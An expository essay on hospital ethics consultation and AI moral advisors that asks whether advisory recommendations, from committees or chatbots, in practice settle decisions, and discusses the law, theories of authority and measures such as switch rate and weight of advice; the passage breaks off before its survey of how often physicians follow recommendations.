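# Advisory AI moral advice and the responsibility of the person who decides

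## Ethics consultation, AI moral advisors and the advisory label

An ethics consultation is a hospital service in which a trained person, team or committee helps with a moral question about a patient's care and may recommend what to do. According to *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations*, part of the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics, the goal is to support informed and deliberate decisions by patients, families and staff. Most of these recommendations have advisory status, which means that the decider, the person with the formal power to make the choice, may reject them. AI systems now give moral advice with the same status. Someone describes a situation to a chatbot, reads an answer about what would be right, and remains free to ignore it.

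Pope (2011), in *Legal Briefing*, traces hospital ethics committees to the panels that allocated scarce dialysis machines and approved abortions in the 1960s. They spread after 1976, when the New Jersey court in the Quinlan case suggested that committees, rather than judges, should review decisions to withdraw treatment. In 1992 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began to require some "mechanism" for handling ethical issues, and most hospitals set up a committee in response. Over 95% of US hospitals now have an ethics service, according to Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues (2026), in *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*, though large teaching hospitals handle most consultations and the median hospital handles only three a year.

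### An ordinary case

Suppose a man of 74 has been on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke. He cannot communicate and left no written instructions. His wife, who has the legal authority to decide for him, wants treatment to continue. His daughter remembers him saying, more than once, that he would never want to be kept alive by a machine. The doctor in charge of his care doubts that he will wake up, doesn't know which of them to follow, and asks for an ethics consultation.

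The request for an ethics consultation usually comes from a doctor. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* covers 243 consultations at one university hospital between 2008 and 2019. Physicians requested 81.1% of them, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%, and one patient made the request alone. The dispute over the ventilator is also typical. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a survey of staff at an academic medical center, respondents' reasons for having called a consultation included conflict, limits on life-sustaining treatment, doubt about a patient's capacity to decide, and doubt about who should speak for a patient who has lost that capacity.

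The consultant starts by finding out what kind of help the physician needs. In a 1997 report that underlies the present opinion, the AMA's ethics council described three kinds of request. Some people want a general point explained, without a particular patient in mind. Others face a dilemma in a live case and cannot find a course of action they can all accept. Others have already taken opposing sides and want the dispute resolved. The council thought consultation was most open to charges of bias in this third kind of request. It added that the kinds blend into one another in practice. The ventilator case, for example, could begin as the physician's dilemma and become a dispute between mother and daughter by the afternoon.

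Next, the consultant must tell the family about the request, since they did not make it, and ask whether they agree to take part. The consultant must respect a refusal, even an unspoken one such as not turning up. The consultant then talks with the wife, the daughter, the physician and the nurses, together or separately. Some disputes are resolved at this stage. For example, the wife may have thought that "withdrawing the ventilator" meant withdrawing pain relief as well. At the university hospital, facilitated meetings like these were enough for most requests, and only about a third went on to a conventional consultation.

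If the disagreement continues, the consultant may make a recommendation, such as withdrawing the ventilator because the man's remarks to his daughter were specific and his family doctor remembers similar ones. The consultant writes this up in the patient's medical record. The AMA expects every service to have standards for doing so, and its 1997 report cites the physician Bernard Lo's view that the record should include the reasons as well as the recommendation. If the family had stayed away, the council would have wanted the consultant to temper the recommendation accordingly.

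The consultant's part ends there. The wife decides whether to consent to withdrawal, and the physician decides whether to write the order. Pope describes this as joint decision making by the physician and the patient or surrogate (the person who decides for a patient who can't). So the case has two deciders, and both have read, or at least heard about, the answer in the chart note.

### The rule of advisory status

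Under the AMA's opinion, physicians who give ethics consultations should act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Patients, physicians, other members of the care team, administrators and "other stakeholders" should not have to accept the consultants' recommendations. However, physicians and other institutional stakeholders should explain their reasoning when they choose not to follow a recommendation in an individual case.

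The second sentence does not mention patients or families. The wife can say no without explaining why, but a physician who says no must give reasons. A physician who says yes has no such duty, so disagreeing takes some effort that agreeing does not. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question about hospitals.

The opinion is a statement of professional ethics and has no legal force of its own. The AMA's position was also less firm in the past. In 1997 its council observed that most consultations were optional and produced advisory recommendations, and that the American Hospital Association strongly urged this arrangement. But the council itself recommended only that each institution state clearly whether its service's recommendations were binding or advisory. The modernized code of 2016 added the explicit rule that nobody has to accept them. The 1997 report also relayed a list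 of possible problems with ethics consultation, including that ethics "experts" may receive "undue deference". Making the advice optional is an obvious remedy for that, provided that people who are free to disagree actually do so.

### Committees whose word has legal effect

An ethics committee's advice does not have to be optional, and legislatures have sometimes made it binding. Pope uses a scheme that the legal scholar John Robertson proposed in 1984, which separates whether the decider must consult the committee from whether the decider must follow its advice. In the classic arrangement, both are optional. A law can make consultation compulsory and leave the advice optional, as Maryland did for providers who think an instruction about life support for an incapacitated patient departs from accepted standards of care. A law can also make both compulsory. When Pope wrote, surrogates in New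 York's nursing homes could refuse most life-sustaining treatment for a resident only if an ethics committee or a court found that the refusal met the statutory standards.

Israel has gone furthest. Its *Patient’s Rights Act* (1996) sets up committees under a chair qualified to be a district court judge, with two specialist physicians, a psychologist or social worker, and a representative of the public or of religion. (Paz and colleagues count a registered nurse as a sixth member.) Certain things can happen only with such a committee's approval. If the man in the example were awake, in grave danger and refusing the ventilator, his doctors could treat him against his will once a committee had confirmed three conditions:

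- he has received the information he needs for an informed choice;
- the treatment should improve his condition significantly;
- there are reasonable grounds to suppose that he will consent in retrospect.

A committee can also allow a clinician to withhold a diagnosis if learning it would seriously harm the patient, or to disclose medical information without consent in order to protect other people's health.

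"Binding" covers two different powers here. The committee can block forced treatment, because the doctor may not proceed without its approval, but approval does not oblige the doctor to proceed. The committee can also overrule a clinician who withholds part of a medical record from a patient. The clinician must report the decision to the committee at once, and the committee may endorse, change or rescind it.

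Outside these matters, Israeli committees only advise, though the same committee often does both jobs. Of the 52 institutions that Paz and colleagues studied, 63.5% had a joint committee that both ruled and advised, and advisory questions made up 46.4% of all applications in 2019–2021. The same members, more than half of whom had no training in ethics, can therefore issue a ruling on one case and an opinion on the next after deliberating in the same way. Only the statute determines which of the two they have produced. By contrast, Norwegian law requires every hospital trust to have a committee but leaves each decision entirely to the treating clinician.

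Texas has a narrower law, aimed at disputes like the one over the ventilator. Suppose the wife insists on continuing and the physician refuses, believing further treatment to be medically inappropriate. Under the Advance Directives Act, which is part of the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, an ethics or medical committee must then review the refusal. The procedure applies only to patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. As the statute now stands, it runs like this:

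1. The wife receives written notice at least seven calendar days before the meeting, and the hospital keeps the patient on life support during the review.
2. She may attend, bring close family and up to four other people (a lawyer among them), and argue her case. She and the treating clinicians then leave, and the committee deliberates in private. The attending physician may not sit on it.
3. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It considers, among other things, whether the treatment would only prolong dying, whether it meets the prevailing standard of care, and whether it goes against the patient's clearly documented wishes.
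4. The wife gets a written decision with an explanation, which also goes into the medical record.
5. If the committee agrees with the physician, the hospital keeps treating the patient while the physician tries to transfer him to someone willing to go on. A 25-day period begins with a formal notice. It can begin later if another hospital would more readily take him after a tracheostomy or the placing of a feeding tube, and the first hospital carries out that procedure.
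6. After the 25th day, neither physician nor hospital has any obligation to provide life-sustaining treatment, though in most circumstances artificial nutrition and hydration must continue.

The wife can ask a court for more time. The judge grants it only if there is a reasonable expectation that a willing physician or facility will be found, so the hearing does not review whether the committee was right. Physicians and hospitals that follow the procedure are immune from civil and criminal liability and from professional discipline. Before the Texas Legislature lengthened the timetable in 2023, families had 48 hours' notice of the meeting and ten days afterwards.

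Under this procedure, the physician still decides whether to stop, as under the AMA's rule, but the committee's agreement takes away the family's legal power to insist and removes the physician's legal risk. That agreement is hard to call mere advice, though it isn't quite binding either.

### AI moral advisors

An AI moral advisor is any AI system, purpose-built or general, that tells a person what would be right or permissible in a case, or helps the person work it out. Philosophers proposed designs for them well before chatbots could discuss ethics. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) presents the best-known design. It starts from the premise that people fall short of their own standards because they lack time, information and attention. For example, a shopper who cares about animals might choose eggs by the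 picture of a hen on the box.

Giubilini and Savulescu's remedy is software that takes in the user's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts, and reports which option best fits those criteria. It could also rank the other options. Most people have no moral theory to enter, so they could instead answer questions about what they think appropriate in various circumstances, and the program would derive rules from their answers and apply them to later cases. Giubilini and Savulescu model the software on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives verdicts that hold for everyone, whereas their advisor gives conditional ones, of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". They argue that this respects the user's autonomy, because the user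 still decides what counts as moral.

Other designs withhold a verdict and aim to improve a person's moral thinking through dialogue. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, distinguish these "Socratic" assistants from advisors of Giubilini and Savulescu's kind, and both from machines intended to make moral decisions without human guidance. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a purpose-built advisor assembled from several language models, and presents the move from autonomous moral machines to advisory ones as a major shift in the field.

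Most AI moral advice probably comes from general chatbots that were not built to give it. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) gave 60 short medical ethics dilemmas to five general models, three times each, and asked for a yes or no with a reason. The models gave a usable answer in 897 of 900 attempts, and the other three were one model declining the same case each time. Because the prompt demanded a yes or no, this shows that the models will give a verdict when told to, but not how often they volunteer one. All five models have newer successors. In pairwise comparisons, the models' answers matched 79% of the time, so a physician who consulted a different model would sometimes have received the opposite recommendation.

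These systems get the advisory label in several ways. In the philosophical proposals, they are designed to advise a human who makes the decision. Liu and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of such advisors, take it as beyond dispute that the user, as final decision maker, has all the power and the responsibility to decide what to do with the advice, whether to accept it without reflection, ignore it or get a second opinion. In commercial products, the label more often comes from small print. A notice near the text box warns that the system can make mistakes, and terms of use commonly tell customers to check the output and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The label can also appear in the answer itself, which may argue for one option over several paragraphs and close with some version of "the final decision is yours".

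The wording is close to the AMA's, but the AMA's rule comes with a procedure. A consultant has to involve the family and document the consultation in the chart, and a physician who departs from the recommendation should explain why. A physician who types the ventilator case into a chatbot typically gets advice labeled advisory without any of these steps, and the daughter won't know that the physician consulted it.

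It may also matter that the adviser is a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount or fail to seek evidence against it. The physician would show this bias by accepting the chatbot's verdict without asking the night nurse, who had heard the man talk about ventilators before his stroke.

The physician and the wife are both formally free, then, to reject the consultant's note and the chatbot's answer. Is that freedom enough to make the choice theirs, and to make them responsible for it, when in practice the advice determines what happens to the patient?

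## Advice, influence and authority: how they differ and how to measure them

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes pointed out that "do this" can express either a command or advice, which he called counsel. He told them apart by the reason the speaker offers. A person who commands expects the hearer to act simply because the speaker wants it, while a person who counsels argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes thought that someone who has promised to obey may be obliged to carry out a command, but that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". He added that promising to follow counsel turns it into a command. By that definition, if a hospital required its physicians to do whatever the ethics committee recommended, the committee would be issuing commands, even if everyone still called its recommendations advisory.

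Hobbes's reason doesn't fit the ventilator dispute well. If the wife or the physician rejects good advice, the patient is the one who suffers. So the rule that nobody has to accept an ethics recommendation needs another justification, such as the physician's professional responsibility or the wife's standing to speak for her husband.

Hobbes also saw that wording could mislead. Some advisers press their advice with metaphors and appeals to emotion, which he called exhortation and took as a sign that the adviser was serving his own interests. People with a right to command, such as generals, often soften an order by phrasing it as advice. His chapter on counsel doesn't discuss an adviser who has no right to command but whose advice people follow as if it were an order. Describing that case requires an account of what following an order involves.

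### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer begins with how an order affects the hearer's reasons. In McMyler's (2014) account, in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, an authoritative directive gives the hearer a reason to do the act and a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. Raz calls the second kind of reason "pre-emptive". The hearer can still think about the excluded considerations, and may even conclude that the order was a mistake, but shouldn't act on them.

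Suppose an Israeli committee refuses to approve forced treatment of a conscious patient. The doctor may still believe the patient would thank her later, but that belief no longer counts towards what she may do, because the ruling has replaced it. If the committee had only given advice, she would have weighed its opinion with everything else she knew, and might still have favored treatment.

Authority can also exist in fact without being legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025), political philosophers call a state a de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or an important group such as officials, believe it has the right to rule. That belief may be mistaken. In moral advice, de facto authority is a recommendation's power to settle what happens, whatever its formal status.

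By Raz's usual test, an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trying to work out the answer themselves. He makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, a friend might pick a better present for your mother than you would, but it may matter more that you choose it. Whether moral choices fall under this exception depends on what makes a choice one's own.

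Raz argues for letting a better judge's view replace one's own, rather than just giving it extra weight. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that an ethics consultant judges 80 cases in 100 correctly and a physician 60, that each case has two possible answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 44 cases, and the consultant will be right in 32 of those. A physician who always defers to the consultant gets 80 cases right. If she instead gives the consultant's view some extra weight and defers in half of the disagreements, but is no better than chance at choosing which half, she gets 70 right, which is better than deciding alone but worse than always deferring.

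Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that people can usually do better than deferring every time, by following the expert except when the expert's answer is highly doubtful. If the physician in the example could spot four of the twelve disagreements in which the consultant was wrong, without any false alarms, she would get 84 cases right. But to spot them she has to keep using her own evidence, which pre-emption rules out. Lackey also points out that a person could follow an expert every time by giving the expert's view enormous weight. Replacement and very heavy weighting lead to the same behavior, so we can't tell which took place from a record of what someone did.

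Lackey concludes that people should always treat experts as advisors whose testimony is evidence, and uses a hospital ethics consultant as an example. The consultant needs to be reliable, but also to explain the issues clearly, listen to the family and answer their questions. This seems right about how people ought to use advice, and it has a practical advantage in ethics, where it is hard to check who is reliable. A family can judge whether a consultant's explanation makes sense even if they can't tell how often the consultant is right.

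In a later passage that McMyler quotes, Raz wrote that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. He therefore did not think that advice is always just one more consideration to weigh. A physician can let a consultant's note pre-empt her own assessment even though nobody has ordered her to. The note's advisory status determines what she must do, but not how she uses the advice in her own reasoning.

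A person can also have good reason to follow someone who has no right to demand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an objection to Raz from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who gives the example of a financial adviser. The client would do better by following the adviser's instructions, but it would be odd to say that the client is accountable to the adviser for ignoring them. One possible reply is that the adviser's recommendations are only conditional, since clients may choose not to pursue more money. This reply applies well to Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed software, which tells users what follows from their own principles. It applies less well to a hospital consultant, because a physician isn't free to stop caring whether she treats the patient rightly. On Raz's account, a sufficiently reliable consultant might therefore have some legitimate authority over the physician,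 even though the hospital calls the advice optional, unless this is a matter that people should decide for themselves.

McMyler doubts that a machine could have authority in this full sense. A driver who takes the exit shown on a GPS may let its directions replace her own sense of the route, but she isn't obeying it. McMyler favors the view that accepting someone's authority involves handing over part of the responsibility for one's actions, and that only agents can take responsibility. It is unclear whether an AI moral advisor could be such an agent. The advisor could have de facto authority either way, since the physician could let a chatbot's advice settle the ventilator case, just as the driver lets the GPS directions settle her route.

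### Recommending and deciding

Defenders of ethics consultation have answered worries about its power by distinguishing recommending from deciding. In *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018) separate ethical deliberation, which may include a recommendation, from the clinical decision that follows. To recommend, they write, is not to order, to act, or to decide for others. They would prefer the word "advice", which they connect with Aristotle's term *symboule*, whose parts mean "deliberation" and "together". On their view, the patient, relatives and clinicians stay free to reject the advice and remain responsible for what they do.

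This is conceptually correct, since somebody else still has to write the order. But it doesn't follow that the outcome remains open, because that depends on how people react to the recommendation.

Professional guidance for ethics consultants suggests that their recommendations often strongly influence physicians. Gasparetto and colleagues report that in 2011 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities cautioned consultants against recommending one course of action when several were ethically justified, since this would be unacceptably authoritarian. The caution makes sense if recommendations tend to settle the decision, but it is hard to see what would be authoritarian about giving the physician one more opinion to consider. Agich (2009), in *The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, finds a similar tension in the origins of ethics consultation services. The bodies that called for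 these services recognized a need for some "authoritative voice" on ethical conflicts in hospitals, and people then worried about the power of whoever supplied it.

### Four physicians who write the same order

Suppose that the consultant recommends withdrawing the ventilator, and that four physicians with identical cases all write the order.

- One had decided to withdraw it before she opened the consultant's note.
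- One had meant to continue. She learned from the note that the man's family doctor remembered the same remarks as his daughter, and she now thinks that withdrawal is right.
- One had meant to continue and only skimmed the reasons. He wrote the order because he assumes that the ethics service knows best. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because a given source says so, rather than because one sees the reasons for it.
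- One still thinks that withdrawal is a mistake. But he would have to explain his disagreement in the chart, and perhaps to the head of the unit and a lawyer as well, so he complied.

The charts would look the same, but the physician who already agreed didn't need the recommendation, and the persuaded physician needed only the facts and arguments that came with it. The recommendation had de facto authority in the full sense only over the physician who deferred and the one who complied. The physician who deferred let it replace his own judgement about what was right, while the one who complied kept his judgement but didn't act on it. He may not think the ethics service has any authority, but he expects his superiors to behave as if it does. He is like a citizen who obeys a government because the police and the courts accept its authority.

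One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the physician would have followed the opposite recommendation if the facts and arguments had stayed the same. The persuaded physician would still withdraw the ventilator, because she would have the same evidence, and so would the one who had already made up her mind. The other two would continue ventilation. The evidence has to stay the same because, if the consultant had advised continuing and left out the family doctor's evidence, the persuaded physician would have continued as she had always intended, and it would look as if she did whatever the consultant advised.

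Researchers can then distinguish deference from compliance by removing the penalty for disagreeing, for example by asking each physician in confidence what ought to happen. The physician who complied will say that treatment should continue, while the one who deferred will repeat the recommendation.

The test has limits. A deferential physician might refuse an outrageous recommendation, such as stopping the man's pain relief, but follow any that seemed reasonable, so an adviser can have real authority within a limited range. Someone who finds the arguments evenly balanced may let the advice break the tie, which is much milder deference than abandoning a firm view. Reversing the arguments along with the recommendation creates another problem, because a fluent adviser, human or AI, might make a convincing case for either answer. If either case would have persuaded the physician, she has reasons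 for her choice, but she would have had reasons that sounded just as good for the opposite one.

Researchers can estimate the influence of advice by presenting the same invented case with opposite recommendations, since a real case can't be rerun. Suppose 200 physicians read the same file, with the same arguments on both sides, but half are advised to withdraw treatment and half to continue it. If 92 of the 100 advised to withdraw treatment choose withdrawal, and 60 of the 100 advised to continue also choose it, the recommendation by itself settled the choice for roughly 32 in every 100, provided that nobody chose the opposite out of defiance. The arguments have to be fairly balanced, or one of the recommendations will look like a mistake.

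### Agreement rate and switch rate

Most studies use simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the decider changed their decision to match the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI systems, gives formulas for both and calls them the "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction".

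The two can differ widely. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 decision-makers who record a view before they see the advice, and nobody whose first view agrees with the advice changes their mind after seeing it.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before the advice | 70 | 90 |
| Agreed after the advice | 92 | 92 |
| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |
| Switched, out of those who first disagreed | 22 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
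| Switch rate | 73% | 20% |

The advice changed 22 decisions in hospital A and 2 in hospital B, although the agreement rates alone would suggest that it had the same power in both. If 92 of 100 deciders end up agreeing with the advice, it could have changed anywhere from 0 to 92 decisions, depending on how many of them agreed from the start.

Real experiments show the same gap. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AI systems. In one task, when all the systems agreed, the average agreement rate was 94% and the switch rate was 67%. In a condition where the systems partly disagreed, agreement with the majority fell only to 85%, but the switch rate fell to 38%. The study treats the high figures under consensus as signs of conformity pressure and overreliance. They may well be, but agreement among several advisers can also be a good reason to reconsider,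 and a switch rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

To calculate a switch rate, researchers need to know what people thought before the advice, which hospitals don't normally record. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to work without first decisions by comparing people who received advice with a control group who didn't. If 70% of the control group chose the recommended option and 92% of the advised group did, the advice raised the share by 22 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 73% again. However, the study counts any movement away from the advice as zero, so its figures can't show whether some people reacted against it. The same problem can arise with before-and-after totals. If five people in hospital A had abandoned the recommended option while 27 adopted it, the totals would still be 70 and 92, but the switch rate would be 90%.

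Switch rates are also unstable when the numbers are small. One more switch in hospital B would raise its rate from 20% to 30%, and the median American hospital, which has three consultations a year, might see only one or two initial disagreements a year. Comparing switch rates between hospitals is risky too, because where nearly everyone agrees, the few who still disagree may be unusually stubborn or may know something unusual about the case.

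The most serious limitation of a switch rate is that it doesn't record why people switched. The formula uses only each person's view before the advice and their decision after it. The 22 people in hospital A could all have been persuaded, like the physician who learned about the family doctor's evidence, and the 73% switch rate would then show that the consultation service was working well. But the rate would also be 73% if they had all deferred, or had all wanted to avoid trouble with the hospital's lawyers. A switch rate therefore measures influence, and researchers need something like the opposite-advice test to find out how much of that influence is authority.

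A low switch rate can also hide authority. In hospital B, 90 deciders may have agreed in advance because they had learned over the years what the committee always recommends and had stopped considering anything else. Advice can also keep people who already agree with it from consulting others, an effect that neither rate measures. A physician who leans towards withdrawal and finds that the consultant agrees may not ask the night nurse, who might have changed the physician's mind.

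Neither rate shows whether people were right to follow the advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, points out. *Knowing About Knowing* uses two measures that do. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both measures need a known correct answer, which a study of moral advice rarely has.

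### Weight of advice

Some judgements are matters of degree. A physician might rate how justified it would be to withdraw the ventilator on a scale from 0 to 100, and advice could move her rating without changing her decision. For such cases, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a judgement moved towards the advice as a fraction of the distance it could have moved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) connects research on reliance with an older tradition of experiments in which a "judge" receives suggestions from an "advisor", and notes that, of the measures it compares, only this one extends to numerical estimates. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the formula:

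weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose the physician first rates withdrawal at 40, learns the consultant rates it at 80, and moves to 70. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first rating and the consultant's, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first rating, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the consultant's. If she had moved away from the advice, the weight would be negative.

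The measure is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, because the distance between them is zero and the formula divides by it. It is also unstable when the two are close. A physician who starts at 78, sees advice of 80 and moves to 79 gets a weight of 0.5 for a change of one point. A high weight doesn't mean that the decision changed. Someone who moves from 0 to 45 after advice of 60 has a weight of 0.75, but if she would withdraw the ventilator only above 50, she still keeps the man on it.

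Like the switch rate, the formula does not show why someone moved, and averages can also hide who moved. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if It Comes from AI?* therefore proposes a two-stage model of whether a person responds to the advice and, if so, how far the person moves. An average weight of 0.75 could come from four physicians who each moved three-quarters of the way to the consultant's rating, which suggests that they combined the advice with their own views. It could also come from three who adopted the consultant's rating exactly and one who ignored it. Only the second pattern looks like deference, although the three might have found the consultant's argument convincing.

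## How hospital ethics recommendations come to settle cases

One of the four physicians in the ventilator example withdrew treatment against his own judgement because he didn't want to explain his disagreement in the chart and perhaps to a lawyer. Physicians also worried about lawsuits in the court case that made ethics committees common.

### Legal cover

Karen Ann Quinlan was 22 and in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted her taken off a ventilator. Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, recount that her physicians would not do this without assurance that nobody could sue. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court gave them that assurance, provided the hospital's ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state". Her physicians could then withdraw life support "without any civil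 or criminal liability" for themselves, her guardian or the hospital, according to the opinion as reproduced in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*.

The Quinlan ruling gave the committee a medical question to answer, which was whether the prognosis was correct. In New Jersey it became known as a "prognosis committee", and its only members were neurologists and neurosurgeons. Courts in other states decided similar cases without giving committees any power to grant immunity. But some hospitals liked the general idea of a committee that could resolve conflicts and keep them out of court.

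In 1991 Annas, a health lawyer, criticized ethics committees in an article titled *Ethics committees: from ethical comfort to ethical cover*. According to a summary in *Abstracts of Note*, a 1992 journal column, he objected that committees were making decisions about patients for which no individual was responsible. He also thought their main function was to protect the institution, and suggested renaming them "risk management" or "liability control" committees. Feutz-Harter, a nurse and lawyer summarized in the same column, took the opposite view and saw committees as a faster alternative to the courts. She thought a committee that acted conscientiously and only gave advice ran little risk of liability. Her point partly supports Annas's complaint. If the committee is safe because it only advised, and the physician is safe because he followed the advice, neither has much to fear from a bad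 recommendation.

Annas and Grodin write that if an ordinary advisory committee of experts agrees that a proposed course is good clinical practice, the chance of a successful lawsuit "approaches zero". But a physician who departs from the committee's advice may be sued if the patient ends up worse off. Suppose the consultant recommends withdrawing the ventilator, the physician keeps the man on it, and he dies two months later after painful complications. His daughter's lawyer would begin with the consultant's note. Annas and Grodin report that at least some physicians they have worked with find it extremely difficult not to take the committee's "advice" (the quotation marks are theirs). This is testimony from two experienced people at one large hospital, so it doesn't show how common this difficulty is. The physicians may overestimate the legal risk, but their fear would affect their decisions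 either way.

Statutes can make the protection explicit. When Pope wrote in 2011, Maryland had a rule for cases in which relatives with equal authority disagreed. If the man on the ventilator had no wife and his two daughters disagreed, the physician or one of the daughters would have had to refer the dispute to the ethics committee. The physician would then not have been liable for lack of consent if he followed the committee's recommendation. Delaware's similar rule also protected physicians from criminal liability and professional discipline. Neither rule protected a physician who acted against the recommendation. Annas and Grodin's statement that hospital committees can't grant immunity is therefore too broad, although it holds for most advisory consultations.

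### The duty to explain and the chart note

Consultants seem to share the AMA's view that a physician who rejects a recommendation should explain why. In Relias Media's *Ethicists’ recommendations aren’t always accepted*, the bioethicist Kayhan Parsi says the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, can always decline a recommendation but should have "a very good reason" and put it in the record. Like the AMA, he doesn't ask physicians who accept a recommendation to give a reason.

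This imbalance probably matters most to physicians who are unsure. A physician with a firm objection can write it down in a few minutes. One who is evenly torn would have to argue in writing against a specialist, on a question she found too hard to answer alone, and she can avoid this by writing the recommended order. Physicians who ask for ethics consultations are often torn, so the duty to explain is hardest for the people most likely to receive a recommendation.

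The duty to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation is sensible because it discourages physicians from dismissing advice out of habit or pride. But a physician can also accept advice out of habit, and nobody will ask her why. Requiring reasons for either choice would remove this imbalance.

The recommendation and the refusal end up in the same medical record, sometimes by law. New York requires its committees' responses in disputes about life support to go into the patient's record, and Texas requires its mental health facilities to document every consultation. A written recommendation is harder for a physician to ignore than a remark in the corridor, because the night nurse, the residents and the next attending physician will see it and may ask why nobody has acted on it. The next attending physician also inherits the duty to explain why, even though she never asked for the advice.

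A specific note exerts more pressure than a vague one, which is compatible with almost any decision. A respondent to the survey in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* complained that consultants sometimes took two or three days to document a case and then wrote something "very general or brief". *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of 48 studies, describes similar complaints from staff at a German university hospital, some of whom remained unclear about what the consultation had concluded. Frush and Curlin, in *Who am I to Say?*, argue that training should prepare consultants to give directive counsel. Such counsel would be more useful to a physician who wants an answer, but also harder to refuse.

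### The request

Annas and Grodin describe another pressure, which begins before the consultant has said anything. When a physician requests a consultation, they write, people assume that she needs expert help and will follow the expert's advice unless she can explain in the record why not. A physician who asks for help and then rejects it can look as if she only wanted to hear one answer. Annas and Grodin suspect that this discourages some physicians from asking at all.

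A request made by someone else doesn't commit the physician in this way. Seres (2016), in *Consequences for Patients and Their Loved Ones When Physicians Refuse to Participate*, discusses a fictional case in which junior doctors ask for a consultation about a dying 17-year-old. Her oncologist, who is powerful in the hospital, refuses to appear before the committee because he never requested its help, and says that even if he had, he wouldn't have to pass its recommendation on to the family. Seres thinks the summons may have felt punitive, and suggests that a committee member who knows the oncologist approach him privately. If keeping the committee's findings from the family could cause actual harm, Seres thinks the committee may have to override him and seek help from the hospital's leadership.

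Physicians also request consultations after making up their minds. In a study included in Bell and colleagues' review, Bahus and Førde interviewed 15 Norwegian doctors about taking end-of-life decisions to an ethics committee. Some wanted moral backing for a decision they had already made. Doctors also said that the committee's discussion had given them legal backing and made colleagues who disagreed more willing to accept the decision. In such cases, the recommendation may end the argument among everyone else without influencing the person who decides.

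### The word "ethics" and the consultant's authority

Turning down advice from "ethics" can sound like a decision to act unethically, even when the consultant would admit that reasonable people differ, whereas a physician who turns down a cardiologist's advice has only disagreed with a colleague about a medical question. The word "ethics" may therefore give a recommendation more force than its arguments deserve.

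The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Clinical Ethics Consultations and the Necessity of NOT Meeting Expectations* (Finder and Bartlett, 2022) lists "Ethics Police" first among six common expectations that consultants face. Relias Media's *Be on Your Best Behavior* describes an experience Craig Klugman had while training as a clinical ethicist alongside a friendly physician. When the physician asked to borrow his stethoscope, Klugman reminded him that he was an ethics student and didn't carry one. From then on the physician was curt and mostly ignored him. The story suggests that the word "ethics" has power, but that it can also lead clinicians to keep ethicists away from their patients.

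In *Authority in Ethics Consultation* (1995), Agich gives a more favorable account of the consultant's influence. He thinks modern writers treat authority mainly as legitimate power and neglect an older meaning. The Latin *auctor* was someone who added something to what already existed, as a witness adds testimony. In Agich's view, a consultant adds reasons to what people are already inclined to do. Both hospital policy and the trust of the people involved in the case authorize the consultant to do this. He calls this epistemic authority, the authority of someone who knows, and distinguishes it from executive authority, which comes with an office.

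This fits the physician in the ventilator example, who changed her mind because of the family doctor's evidence. It fits less well when the consultant meets resistance. Agich advises a consultant whose physician ignores obvious patient rights to appeal calmly to the medical hierarchy, and notes that a reminder of the law can have a "sobering effect". He insists that the consultant's authority is still epistemic, because the consultant is using knowledge of the rules. That may be true of the consultant, but a physician who gives way because his superiors got involved is responding to their power. Agich also observes that ethicists who wear white coats or carry pagers may gain some of the power these signify in a hospital, whether or not they intend to.

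Hospital ethics recommendations could gain more authority as the profession becomes more formal. Kusterbeck reports that Claudia Sotomayor, who heads an ethics service in Washington, expects this change to make people take recommendations more seriously.

### How often people follow the recommendations

If these pressures are strong, physicians should rarely reject ethics recommendations. Bell and colleagues' review, which covers research up to May 2021, includes several studies that bear on this:

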